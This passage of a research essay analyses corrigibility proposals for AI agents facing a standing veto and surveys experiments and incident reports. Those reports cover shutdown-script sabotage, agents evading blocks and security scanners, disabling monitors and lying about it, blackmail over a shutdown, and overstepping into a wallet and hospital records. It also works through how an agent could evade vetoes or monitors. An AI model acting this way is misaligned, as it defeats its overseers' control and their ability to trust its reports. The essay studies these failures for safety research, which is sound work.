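Designers can set a single compensating reward for a shutdown, but with a standing veto they have to recalculate the reward for every order. If they fixed it at 7, the agent would gain when the manager cancelled a glove order that was only 1 better than its fallback, so it would propose glove orders that the manager was likely to cancel. The reward also has to account for later effects of a cancellation, such as a shortage on Thursday.

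If the designers set every compensatory reward correctly, the agent acts as though no veto will happen. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, call this "effective disbelief", and safe interruptibility has the same aim. The two also want an agent to switch smoothly from one reward function to another, as if it hadn't expected the change. A shutdown requires one such switch, but a veto requires two, because the agent has to accept the fallback and then return to its old goal for the next order.

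Small errors in the payment add up. Suppose the agent earns 1 per step, has a discount factor of 0.99 and loses 0.5 from each veto. If the payment is 0.6, the agent gains 0.1 every time the manager cancels an order, for a discounted total of 10 if it can get her to cancel all of them. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) mentions a related problem: the agent gains by making itself expect high utility just before a shutdown. With vetoes, it could do this again the next day.

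#### When to calculate the payment

Timing also matters, because the payment in *Human Control* depends on the average value the agent expects before it learns how a particular order will turn out. The agent therefore does best by maximising the average value of the orders the manager lets through. If she cancels syringe orders at random, that average is 4. If the agent arranges for her to receive a warning whenever the syringes don't fit, the average rises to 10, and the hospital benefits. But suppose half of the good orders are worth 12 and half are worth 8. The agent could then do what researchers call managing the news, by getting her to cancel the orders worth 8 as well. That would raise the average to 12, but the hospital would get the fallback of 3 instead of 8 for each of those orders.

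The designers could avoid the problem by calculating the payment after the agent learns whether the syringes fit. A cancelled bad order then leaves the agent with −20, the same as if the order had gone through. So the agent has no reason to get good orders cancelled, but it also has no reason to warn the manager about bad ones.

#### Would the agent keep the cancel button working?

Arbital's *Utility indifference* lists three aims for a switch that changes an AI's goal: the AI should want to preserve the switch, should not want to prevent anyone from pressing it, and should not want to cause anyone to press it. The payment helps with the last two. *Human Control* objects that an indifferent agent plans as if no shutdown request will come, so it need not preserve equipment used only during shutdown.

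The objection also applies to a cancel button. If the link to the manager's screen required a small monthly fee, the agent would have no reason to pay it. But in practice, a veto channel is easier to protect than an off switch. The hospital can route every payment through the manager's screen, so the agent can't buy anything while the screen is down. And while a broken off switch could go unnoticed for years, a manager who cancels one order in ten will soon notice if the button stops working, because the chance that she doesn't try it during 50 orders is about 0.5%.

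An indifferent agent may also bypass the button by accident. Carey considers a version in which the compensating reward equals whatever the agent expects once it reaches the state with the button. In Carey's example, the agent enters that state only because avoiding it is slightly worse. Similarly, the purchasing agent orders from the catalogue page, which nobody checks, if the same syringes are a cent cheaper there. Carey suggests giving the agent the reward it would have expected if it had avoided shutdown. This doesn't fully solve the problem for vetoes, because the manager approves most orders and the agent gets no compensation for those, so the cheaper page is still better.

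*Human Control* also describes a fix called causal indifference. The agent plans both for getting the request and for not getting it, but ignores its own influence on whether the request comes. Under a standing veto, the purchasing agent could treat each order as having a fixed 10% chance of cancellation, so it would keep a second supplier in reserve. If the designers heavily penalised it for carrying out a cancelled order, it would also keep the link to the screen working, because it would need the link to comply. According to *Human Control*, causal indifference still gives the agent no reason to inform the human properly, so it might describe its orders badly.

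### No preference about when shutdown happens

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences only between same-length trajectories (POST). A trajectory is everything an agent does and encounters until shutdown, and its length is the number of steps before shutdown. A POST agent may prefer one 100-step trajectory to another, but it has no preference between a 100-step trajectory and a 10-step one.

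If an agent merely valued two trajectories of different lengths equally, one extra euro in the longer one would give it a reason to delay shutdown. The lack of preference therefore has to persist however much either trajectory is improved, as it does under POST.

Thornley argues that a competent agent with no preference between two outcomes won't give anything up to make one of them more likely, so it behaves as if it couldn't affect when shutdown happens. An earlier version of the proposal expresses this with a rule called *timestep dominance*, which requires the agent to prefer one option to another if the first is at least as good for every possible time of shutdown and better for at least one.

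A veto doesn't change the length of the trajectory. If the manager cancels the bulk order and the agent then works through 100 more orders, the trajectory is as long as it would have been without the cancellation, but worth 53 instead of 60. POST allows the agent to prefer the trajectory worth 60, and a competent purchasing agent will prefer it.

Timestep dominance gives the same result for the standing veto. Take the agent that earns 1 per step without vetoes and 0.95 with them, and suppose that disabling either the cancel button or the off switch costs it 2. Without discounting, it expects to earn:

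| Steps before shutdown | Leave both alone | Disable the cancel button | Disable the off switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5 | 8 | 7.5 |
| 40 | 38 | 38 | 36 |
| 100 | 95 | 98 | 93 |

The agent compares only outcomes with the same time of shutdown, so disabling the off switch is worse in every row and the agent leaves the switch alone. Disabling the cancel button is worse in the first row and better in the last, so timestep dominance permits either choice. Thornley's later version has the agent maximise expected utility while ignoring any effect on the time of shutdown. If the agent gives the three rows equal weight, it expects 48 from disabling the cancel button and 47.5 from leaving it alone, so it disables the button. If it could disable the button without giving up any utility, it would do better in every row, so timestep dominance would require it to do so.

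#### Traffic, theft and the threat of shutdown

Thornley doesn't discuss vetoes of single actions, but does discuss other kinds of interference. One worry is that a POST robot wouldn't bother to avoid getting hit by a car. Thornley replies that only a shutdown signal ends a trajectory. Being disabled by a car makes the robot's trajectory worse but no shorter, so the robot can prefer to wait for the road to clear. In Thornley's example, crossing at once has an expected utility of 2 and waiting has 3. This answers the worry about cars, but it also means that a POST agent can prefer to avoid a manager's veto, since a veto doesn't end the trajectory either.

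POST also makes the threat of shutdown a weaker deterrent against evading vetoes. Suppose the purchasing agent can push a cancelled bulk order through, but the manager will almost certainly switch it off the next day if it does. An ordinary agent complies, because evading the veto would gain it 7 but lose it later work worth 50. A POST agent compares evading with complying separately for each possible shutdown time. If shutdown comes tomorrow, evading is worth 10 and complying is worth 3. If shutdown comes much later, evading is worth 60 and complying is worth 53. Evading is better by 7 in both cases, so the agent pushes the order through and then lets the manager switch it off.

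Thornley accepts that POST makes agents reckless in this way, giving the example of an agent that steals money although this makes early shutdown very likely. Thornley replies that people can shut the agent down and retrain it to care about not stealing. The hospital could likewise retrain its agent until an evaded veto was worth 0 instead of 10, and the agent would then comply. But this means training the agent directly to accept vetoes, and Thornley offers POST as a further defence because direct training might fail for shutdown. If direct training fails for vetoes, POST doesn't make the agent accept them, but it lets the hospital shut the agent down and retrain it.

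Thornley also mentions that the same kind of condition could apply wherever designers want an agent to have preferences within certain contexts but not between them. The contexts could be patterns of vetoes. An agent with preferences only between trajectories in which the manager vetoes the same steps would have no reason to give up 2 to disable the cancel button, because doing so would leave it 2 worse off under every pattern. This extension looks promising but difficult. Twenty orders allow more than a million patterns of vetoes, and an agent that ignored its influence on the manager's decisions would keep proposing orders that she was nearly certain to cancel.

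#### Training and an objection

Agents can learn POST in simple settings. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* describes work by Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026), who trained agents in gridworlds where stepping on a button made the game longer. The training reward encouraged the agents to vary the game's length, and they learned to choose between lengths almost at random. They also scored well on usefulness, measured by how much they collected within each length, and came close to the maximum. But an agent could collect more within a given length by stopping a supervisor from blocking its moves, so a high usefulness score wouldn't show that it accepts vetoes.

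Hudson objects that a POST agent's choices can depend heavily on what would happen in very unlikely events, and that this can make the agent much less useful or give it a reason to resist. In the veto example, the agent pushes the order through partly because it gives weight to the unlikely case in which shutdown comes much later.

### The corrigibility transformation

Hudson's own proposal changes an agent's reward so that it accepts changes to its goal, which Hudson calls *updates*. The construction has three parts:

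1. With every action, the agent also chooses whether to accept or reject any update that arrives. Rejecting costs nothing.
2. Its reward for the action is the value it predicts under its original goal *if it rejects updates*. It receives this reward immediately, whether it rejects updates or accepts them, and its discount factor for these new rewards is 0.
3. It gets a small bonus for accepting.

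An agent that could reject every update without penalty would gain nothing by sabotaging the update mechanism, so ordinary work has a higher predicted value than sabotage. The bonus then makes accepting an update slightly better than rejecting it.

Formally, an update replaces the agent's goal, and Hudson treats shutdown as a switch to the goal of shutting down at once. A veto isn't an update in this sense, because the agent keeps its goal and loses only one action. But the construction can be adapted. Suppose the manager is going to cancel the bulk order, the purchasing agent can disable the cancel button for 2, and the bonus for accepting is 1:

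| Agent's choice | Value under the original goal | Transformed reward |
|---|---|---|
| Propose the order and reject any veto | 60 | 60 |
| Propose the order and accept any veto | 53 | 61 |
| Disable the button and reject any veto | 58 | 58 |
| Disable the button and accept any veto | 58 | 59 |

The transformed agent proposes the order and accepts the veto. If it uses the same prediction to evaluate accepting and rejecting, accepting is better by 1 even when the prediction is wrong. Prediction errors therefore affect the choice to accept less than they affect a compensating reward.

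The adaptation works only if the prediction assumes that the agent will also reject all *later* vetoes. If it assumes only that the agent will reject the current veto, the agent with a discount factor of 0.99 that loses 5 in total to the standing veto would get a transformed reward nearly 3 higher for disabling the button, because doing so would prevent the future vetoes. Hudson's construction avoids this by predicting what an agent with the original goal would achieve if it kept pursuing that goal.

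The hospital would also have to let the agent decline a cancellation, and rely on the bonus to make sure it never did. This is because in Hudson's model, an agent that can't ignore a stop request does best to unplug the switch. Similarly, an agent that can't refuse a cancellation has more reason to attack the cancel button. Hudson warns that the transformation doesn't discourage sabotage that has no downside for the agent. If splitting a large order to keep it off the screen were free, the agent would have no reason to avoid it, so the hospital might add a small charge for each order.

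#### Performance after the first veto

Hudson proves that, under certain conditions, the transformed agent serves its original goal as well as an ordinary agent would until the first update signal arrives. For shutdown, this guarantee covers most of what matters, because the agent has no work to do afterwards. But if the manager cancels one order in ten, her first veto comes at the tenth order on average, and the agent keeps working after it. The veto doesn't change the agent's goal, so the argument for accepting vetoes applies again to the next order. The performance guarantee doesn't restart in the same way, because the agent plans as if it will reject vetoes that it then accepts.

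The 20-step plan to replace the infusion pumps is worth 100 unless the manager vetoes a step. With a 5% chance of a veto at each step, its expected value is about 36. The transformed agent accepts her vetoes but ignores their likelihood when it chooses a plan, so it values this one at 100 and would choose it over a plan worth 50 that needs no approval.

Hudson tested the transformation in two gridworlds. In one, an agent could disable a tile that sent a proper shutdown signal and another that sent an improper one. The transformed agent usually disabled only the improper tile, as Hudson intended. Agents with ordinary rewards, with extra rewards for updates, or with a hard-coded rule to accept proper updates almost never disabled only that tile. With this distinction, the hospital's agent could ignore a supplier who broke into the system to cancel a competitor's orders.

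In the other gridworld, an agent picked fruit. If it picked unripe fruit under supervision, it received an update that made it pick only ripe fruit. The update resembles a correction more than a shutdown, because the agent kept working. The transformed agent came closest to the behaviour Hudson wanted. An agent with a large reward for updates also did well, but it often ignored ripe fruit beside it and went looking for an update. Neither test included a veto of a single action.

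### Ranked objectives

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* ranks an agent's objectives, with deference first and the task last. Its one-round result also holds for vetoes. The second objective, preserving the off switch, is easy to adapt to vetoes by measuring whether the cancel button works instead.

The weight on waiting must be much larger than the weight on the task. If a syringe order can be worth anything from −20 to +10, the paper's conditions require it to be more than 80 times as large, even in the most favourable case. No order is then good enough to make the agent skip approval.

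The second objective penalises the agent for any change in the probability that the switch works, including an improvement. If the cancel button broke, the agent could truthfully tell the manager but would be penalised for repairing it. Soares and colleagues wanted corrigible agents to repair safety measures or at least report the damage. This flaw matters more for a veto than for shutdown, because a cancel button in daily use probably needs repairs more often than an off switch does. A designer would do better to penalise only changes that make the button less reliable.

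#### The price of asking every time

An off switch can sit unused for months while the agent works. But if the agent needs approval for every action, its manager has to keep answering requests. With 300 orders a day and 30 seconds for each, she spends two and a half hours a day on approvals. If "action" includes every page the agent opens and every price it compares, she could get thousands of requests a day.

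An agent with ranked objectives always asks, even when the human's answer makes things worse. In the file-deletion example from the partially observable off-switch game, always asking earned an average of 1, while the best policy earned 7/4 by asking only about modern code. The agent therefore gives up more than two fifths of what it and the human could achieve together. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* presents this unconditional deference as robustness. It is reasonable for an off switch that people rarely use, but it loses a lot of value when applied to everyday purchases.

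A manager who gets hundreds of routine requests is also likely to stop reading them. The hospital could require approval only for orders above €1,000, but the agent could then avoid the penalty for acting without approval by splitting a large order into small ones. The designers would need to count related orders as one action, which is harder than counting requests.

In the multi-step version, the conditions on all the objectives can hold together only if the discount factor is below one eleventh, which is a tighter limit than the condition on the deference reward alone would set. The theorem therefore covers only agents that give very little weight to rewards beyond the next step.

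### Shutdown instructability

*Human Control* defines a standard for agents rather than a particular reward. A *shutdown instructable* agent must be obedient, which means it shuts down whenever the human asks. It must also ensure that the human is vigilant, which means she asks for shutdown whenever, on the information she has, shutdown is better than letting the agent continue. Finally, it must be cautious, which means that shutting it down does no harm on average. The paper proves that, with such an agent, the human does at least as well as a neutral outcome with a utility of 0.

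**Obedience** is the easiest condition to translate to vetoes. A cancelled order must not go through, whether the purchasing agent places it itself, splits it up or gets another agent to place it. This must hold even for cancellations the manager would never normally make. The agent may still propose the order again, since the manager can cancel it again.

**Vigilance** now means that she cancels every order that is worse than its fallback, given what she knows. She may also cancel good orders, so a manager who cancels everything counts as vigilant. The agent has to give her enough information to recognise bad orders. *Human Control* requires vigilance with certainty and acknowledges that constant supervision may be impractical. Certainty is harder to achieve with vetoes. If 60 of the day's 300 orders are bad and she catches each independently with 99% probability, she has only about a 55%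 chance of catching them all.

**Caution** is meant to stop an agent from making itself indispensable. Suppose the purchasing agent waits until a ward has almost run out of syringes and then proposes a poor order worth −4. If the manager cancels it, the ward runs short, which is worth −5, so even a vigilant manager approves the order. A cautious agent would have to propose orders early enough for the manager to refuse them safely.

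Cancellations that are harmless individually can cause harm together. The hospital may cope if the manager cancels an order from one glove supplier but run out of gloves if she cancels orders from both. The proof in *Human Control* extends to a series of vetoes, provided she counts the later effects of each decision. Whenever a vigilant manager lets an order through, the hospital's expected outcome is at least as good as if she had cancelled it. Applying this to each order, from the last back to the first, shows that the hospital's expected outcome overall is at least as good as if she cancelled every order. So the agent is cautious if cancelling every order would not harm the hospital, which is close to the requirement that shutdown be harmless.

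*Human Control* suggests treating a long task as a separate shutdown problem at each step, and says that a system is unlikely to resist further corrections once it has shut down. After a veto, the agent is still running and can resist the next one, so it has to stay obedient and keep the manager informed for as long as it works.

The paper's own method maximises reward subject to the three conditions. Vigilance and caution both depend on what the human values, and the paper concedes that designers who could specify her values exactly would have little need for her instructions. In the hospital, designers might approximate caution by requiring the agent to keep a week's stock in reserve.

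| Proposal | What it secures for shutdown | What it secures for a veto |
|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | No reason to prevent or cause shutdown if the payment is right, but no reason to maintain the switch | The same, if designers recalculate the payment for every order |
| Causal indifference | No reason to influence the request, and a reason to prepare for it | The same, if the agent treats the chance of each veto as fixed, but no reason to inform the manager properly |
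| Preferences only between same-length trajectories | No willingness to give anything up to change when shutdown happens | No acceptance of vetoes, and a weaker deterrent against evading them, unless designers extend the idea to patterns of vetoes |
| Corrigibility transformation | Acceptance of shutdown and new goals, with full performance until the first signal | Acceptance, if the agent can decline every veto for free and its reward assumes that it does, but poor planning when vetoes are common |
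| Ranked objectives | Deference in a single round, whatever the human's error rate | The same, but the manager has to approve every action |
| Shutdown instructability | An outcome at least as good as a neutral one, if all three conditions hold | The same, if the manager cancels every bad order and the hospital could cope if she cancelled them all |

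## What do current AI systems do when an action is blocked or a stop is ordered?

Companies run AI agents that write software, search databases and send messages, and people sometimes block these agents' actions or shut the agents down. In controlled experiments, researchers have tested how models respond to shutdown, mostly using models from 2025. The evidence on blocked actions comes mainly from incident reports and usage figures that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2026.

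### A shutdown notice during a maths test

Palisade Research, an organisation that studies AI risks, ran the best-known experiments on shutdown. In *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025) gave language models simple maths problems. Partway through, the model saw a notice that its computer was about to shut down. It could let this happen and leave the remaining problems unsolved, or it could tamper with the shutdown script. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the script in 79 of 100 runs.

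Three OpenAI models sabotaged the shutdown script in some runs even when told to "allow yourself to be shut down". Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro always complied with that instruction, and Grok 3 and two Claude 4 models never resisted even without it.

Some readers objected that the instructions conflicted, because a model that allowed the shutdown couldn't finish its task. Schlatter and colleagues then tried clearer wordings, which reduced resistance but didn't end it. Codex-mini, a coding model, still prevented the shutdown in 47% of runs when instructed to allow it even if the task was unfinished.

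*Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Palisade Research's 2026 follow-up, covered thirteen models. Without an order to allow shutdown, the three most capable models (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. With the order, GPT-5 stopped resisting and o3 resisted in only 2% of runs, but Grok 4 still resisted in 72%. Grok 4's rate fell only to 67% when Palisade added that shutdown should go ahead even if it interfered with the task, but it fell to 2% when Palisade added that the order took priority over every other instruction. In another 2026 experiment, Palisade tested a robot controlled by a language model. In simulated trials, an order to allow shutdown again reduced resistance but did not eliminate it.

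In one variation, the warning added that the computer held the only copy of the model, which would never run again. Every model that Schlatter and colleagues tested resisted more when given this warning. The addition shouldn't affect a model whose only goal is to finish the maths problems, since a temporary shutdown would end the test just as a permanent one would. But Schlatter and colleagues think the models probably recognised the warning as fiction, so the result is weak evidence that permanence matters to them.

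### Were the instructions just unclear?

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar test by the company's interpretability team. The model asked for one problem at a time and could submit its answers only at the end. The third problem came with a notice that asking for the next one would shut the machine down, so a model that complied would also lose the answers it already had. The team ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each condition:

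| Condition | Runs in which the model complied at once |
|---|---|
| No instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Instruction to comply if a shutdown notice came | 84% |
| Instruction that shutdown took priority over the task, with an explanation of how to comply | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that a newer model would replace it | 100% |
| No instruction, but the order to shut down came after the model submitted its answers | 100% |

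The 7% in the first row covers only runs in which Gemini immediately requested the next problem. The team counted everything else as non-compliance, including attempts to submit answers early or save them, which are sensible precautions before a stop. Gemini therefore did not necessarily resist in all of the other 93% of runs. In some runs with the basic instruction to comply, though, it did try to disable the shutdown script.

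The clearest instructions also got o3 and o4-mini to comply fully. Google DeepMind concluded that the models were trying to finish a task under ambiguous instructions, and that the test gives little evidence of a drive to survive. The team didn't claim its wording would work everywhere, and Palisade's clearer wordings worked less well in the team's own test.

Gemini also seems to have treated some runs as puzzles. When it had no instruction about shutdown, its reasoning in 33% of the non-compliant runs mentioned that the notice might be part of the challenge. With the basic instruction to comply, non-compliant runs were rarer, but 89% of them included this reasoning.

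A critic in the discussion below the post replied that clear instructions don't remove the underlying reasoning. On this view, the model still infers that shutdown would prevent it from finishing, but gives more weight to an explicit order. Developers can write such an order for shutdown, but not for every other unwanted action that would help with a task. A defender of the post argued that a model avoiding shutdown to finish its current task is enough to explain the results, without it trying to keep itself running in general.

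Both sides can accept that the models resisted because shutdown would stop them from finishing their task, which is Omohundro's argument applied to a single task. By the same reasoning, we would expect a model to resist a veto if it needs the blocked action to finish. Google DeepMind's results show that a clear order can outweigh this reason to resist, at least in a maths test where nothing else is at stake.

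### Agents that continue after a block

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company's earlier models stopped when they ran into a restriction and returned to the user, while a newer model, trained to work for very long periods, often kept trying. In one case, OpenAI had told the newer model to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal chat service, but the rules of the benchmark called for a public submission. The model spent an hour finding a way around the restrictions on outside access and submitted its results publicly.

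In another case, a security scanner blocked the model, which then disguised what it was sending. The model wrote in both its reasoning and its comments to the user that it did this to get past the scanner. OpenAI paused access to the model, trained it further and added a monitor that can pause a session. OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious evasion in the next several weeks.

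By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes one in which a government website refused an agent's request for data. The agent kept trying until it found a way in, then downloaded 24 years of hospital bed records without permission. In its reasoning, it had questioned several times whether this was ethical. An automated grader marked some of the agent's answers as correct, which could reinforce the behaviour if training used those grades.

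An agent can also respond to a single veto by putting pressure on the person who made it. Anthropic (2026) recounts that a maintainer of matplotlib, a software library for drawing charts, rejected code from an autonomous agent, which then published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision. The best-known shutdown case is a simulation that *Revisiting the shutdown problem* also describes. Claude 4 learned from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair, and it threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. These two cases can't show whether vetoes or shutdowns lead to manipulation more often, but the first shows that an agent may resort to manipulation even when it has lost only one piece of work.

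ABC Audio's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) summarises two further cases that OpenAI disclosed on 20 October. One agent was told not to send messages during a chat search, and took this as a reason to turn off automatic alerts to the security team. The other removed a monitoring tool from a program to match a reference version, then falsely told the user it hadn't. NDTV's *OpenAI Says 2 Of Its AI Agents Disabled Their Own Safety Monitors* adds that OpenAI couldn't yet tell whether the agents were overzealous or tended to evade monitoring.

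Neither agent was reacting to a block, but this kind of behaviour may matter more than evading one. A manager can't veto an action she doesn't know about, so an agent that disables alerts weakens her standing veto as a whole.

Most blocks probably end without trouble. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a setting called auto mode, in which a classifier reviews actions in place of the user. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Claude usually responds to a block by finding a safer approach or asking the user. For example, when an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the report on a public site instead. Auto mode blocked this and asked the user what to do next.

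Anthropic doesn't report how often Claude tries to get around a block. Such a rate can't be calculated from OpenAI's incident reports either, because nobody files a report when an agent accepts a refusal. There are therefore no rates for vetoes to compare with Palisade's rates of shutdown resistance.

#### When vetoes add up to a stop

Auto mode also stops the agent after repeated vetoes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that each refusal comes with an instruction to look for a safer path and not to work around the block. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the system stops the agent and hands the decision to a human, or ends the process if there is no user interface.

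An agent that planned ahead would have little reason to avoid the first refusal but a strong reason to avoid the third in a row. The classifier's mistakes would rarely bring it to that point. In Anthropic's tests on its own employees' use, the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. At that rate, an agent that took only harmless actions would reach twenty refusals after about 5,000 reviewed actions on average.

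### How often do people refuse or interrupt?

Under Claude Code's manual setting, the user has a standing veto over commands and edits. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users approve 97% of these requests. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. At a 3% veto rate, the earlier agent that earns 1 per step would lose 1.5 in total, which is less than the 2 it would give up to disable the veto.

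People refuse few requests partly because they aren't paying attention. In a study Anthropic commissioned, 1,053 paid testers were shown one clearly dangerous command per session, among other requests, and only 13.6% refused it. They refused about 17% of such commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. The auto mode classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers may have been less careful than usual because they weren't working on their own projects, although they knew they were being evaluated. The 89% figure may also overstate how well the classifier works, since it let through 17% of 52 real cases of Claude overstepping its instructions in an earlier test.

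Even an agent that shares a human's goals has less reason to defer to her if she misses this many bad actions. Suppose the purchasing agent's manager approves 86% of bad syringe orders, the same share of dangerous commands that the testers let through. If the agent is 80% sure that an order is good, it does best to ask her only if she wrongly cancels fewer than about 7% of good orders, compared with 50% if she caught every bad order. If the agent is 99% sure, the limit for the inattentive manager drops to about 0.3%. Claude Code users refuse 3% of all requests, which is low enough for the less confident agent but perhaps not for the more confident one.

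Users often give up the step-by-step veto. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let Claude Code run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience do so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent) compared with 5% for new users. They seem to intervene occasionally instead of approving every action. An interruption still works like a veto, since Claude can carry on afterwards.

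Many interruptions happen for reasons other than a bad action. In 32% of the interruptions Anthropic classified, the user supplied missing technical context or corrections. In another 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help. An agent that treated every interruption as evidence of a mistake would often be wrong.

In ordinary use, Claude also defers to users by stopping voluntarily. On complex tasks, it asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and 11% of its stops were to get approval or confirmation before acting. Anthropic cautions, however, that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

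### Why do agents persist?

At least three things could explain why an agent keeps going after a block. It may have learned a habit of completing tasks, it may think it has permission, or it may expect more vetoes and try to prevent them. Only the last involves the reasoning behind the standing-veto calculation.

**Task completion habits.** Reinforcement learning usually rewards a model for finishing a task but not for stopping. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) examines how agents in a security evaluation broke into another AI company's systems in July. The agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that seemed impossible. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed among themselves. OpenAI also found that training had reinforced complex forms of cheating. It now rewards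 models for stopping safely when a task is broken or impossible.

A reader of Palisade's post tested this explanation on three of the OpenAI models. Under new instructions, a model earned points for solving problems until a shutdown notice came, and after that only for allowing the shutdown. The models then avoided shutdown in at most 1 of 100 runs, and in at most 2 of 100 when warned that they would never run again. This suggests that the earlier resistance came more from a habit of completing the task than from a wish to survive. But the new instructions were also clearer, so the test can't show whether the models had resisted out of habit or because they misunderstood the original instructions.

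Two cases are hard to explain by task completion alone. Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI* (2026) describes an agent that knew web access was off limits but found a way to get it. The agent kept developing its workaround after finding another route to an answer, and even after the task had ended. In a simulation described in *I'm sorry Hal I can't say that* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro was ordered to delete files that included another AI agent, but it saved a copy of that agent and hid what it had done.

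**Misread permission.** The agent that turned off security alerts had taken an instruction about chat messages to cover the alerts too. Forlini describes another OpenAI agent that found a cryptocurrency wallet the testers hadn't given it. It questioned whether it was allowed to use the money, decided it was because it had found the information publicly, and made a payment. When it later questioned the ethics of this again, it reasoned that the funds were effectively abandoned. During the Hugging Face incident, an agent that had stopped over doubts about authorisation went ahead after another agent posted "GO". Anthropic attributes the misbehaviour in its own incident log to overeagerness, and wrote that it didn't currently see models pursuing their own goals in practice.

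An agent may also forget a restriction. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and that training them to remember helped them follow their restrictions. But neither misreading nor forgetting explains the behavior of the agent that described itself as evading a scanner.

An agent might weaken oversight because it expects humans to veto its later actions. Clark's experiment showed that current models can reason this way about an imaginary agent, but none of the incidents above clearly shows an agent acting on such reasoning. The two monitoring cases come closest, because each agent disabled a continuing safeguard, but the reasons OpenAI reported concerned the task at hand. Those may not be the real reasons, since models often explain their own behaviour inaccurately, as Schlatter and colleagues point out.

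The explanations predict different results if researchers change one thing at a time:

| Change | Task completion habit | Misread permission | Reasoning about future vetoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| State plainly that a refusal covers every other route | Some persistence remains | Persistence stops | Some persistence remains |
| Train the model to stop safely when a task is impossible, with the same instructions | Persistence falls | Little change | Little change |
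| Tell the agent that the same reviewer will check much more work later | Little change | Little change | More attempts to disable the review |

Google DeepMind's last condition, in which the order to stop came after the task, does not rule out reasoning about the future. The model had no further work to expect, so a shutdown could not prevent any. A better test would include a promise of more problems after the first set.

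### Testing a veto and a shutdown in the same task

Palisade and Google DeepMind varied the wording and timing of a shutdown order. The conditions they describe don't include a veto that blocks one action and lets the model continue. Their maths test could easily include one. Suppose a model has ten problems to solve, each answer counts as soon as the model gives it, and the model could tamper with whatever is about to stop it. After the third problem, it learns that one of three things will happen:

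- The system will refuse to let it answer the fourth problem, so it loses one problem.
- The system will refuse each of the remaining seven problems in turn, so it loses seven.
- The system will shut it down, so it also loses seven.

If the model resists the shutdown and the seven refusals equally often, and the single refusal less often, the lost work explains its behaviour. If it resists the shutdown more often than the seven refusals, that would suggest it is reacting to shutdown itself, perhaps by imitating stories about machines that don't want to die. If it resists the single refusal as often as the other two, the size of the loss matters little, which would fit a habit of working around any obstacle.
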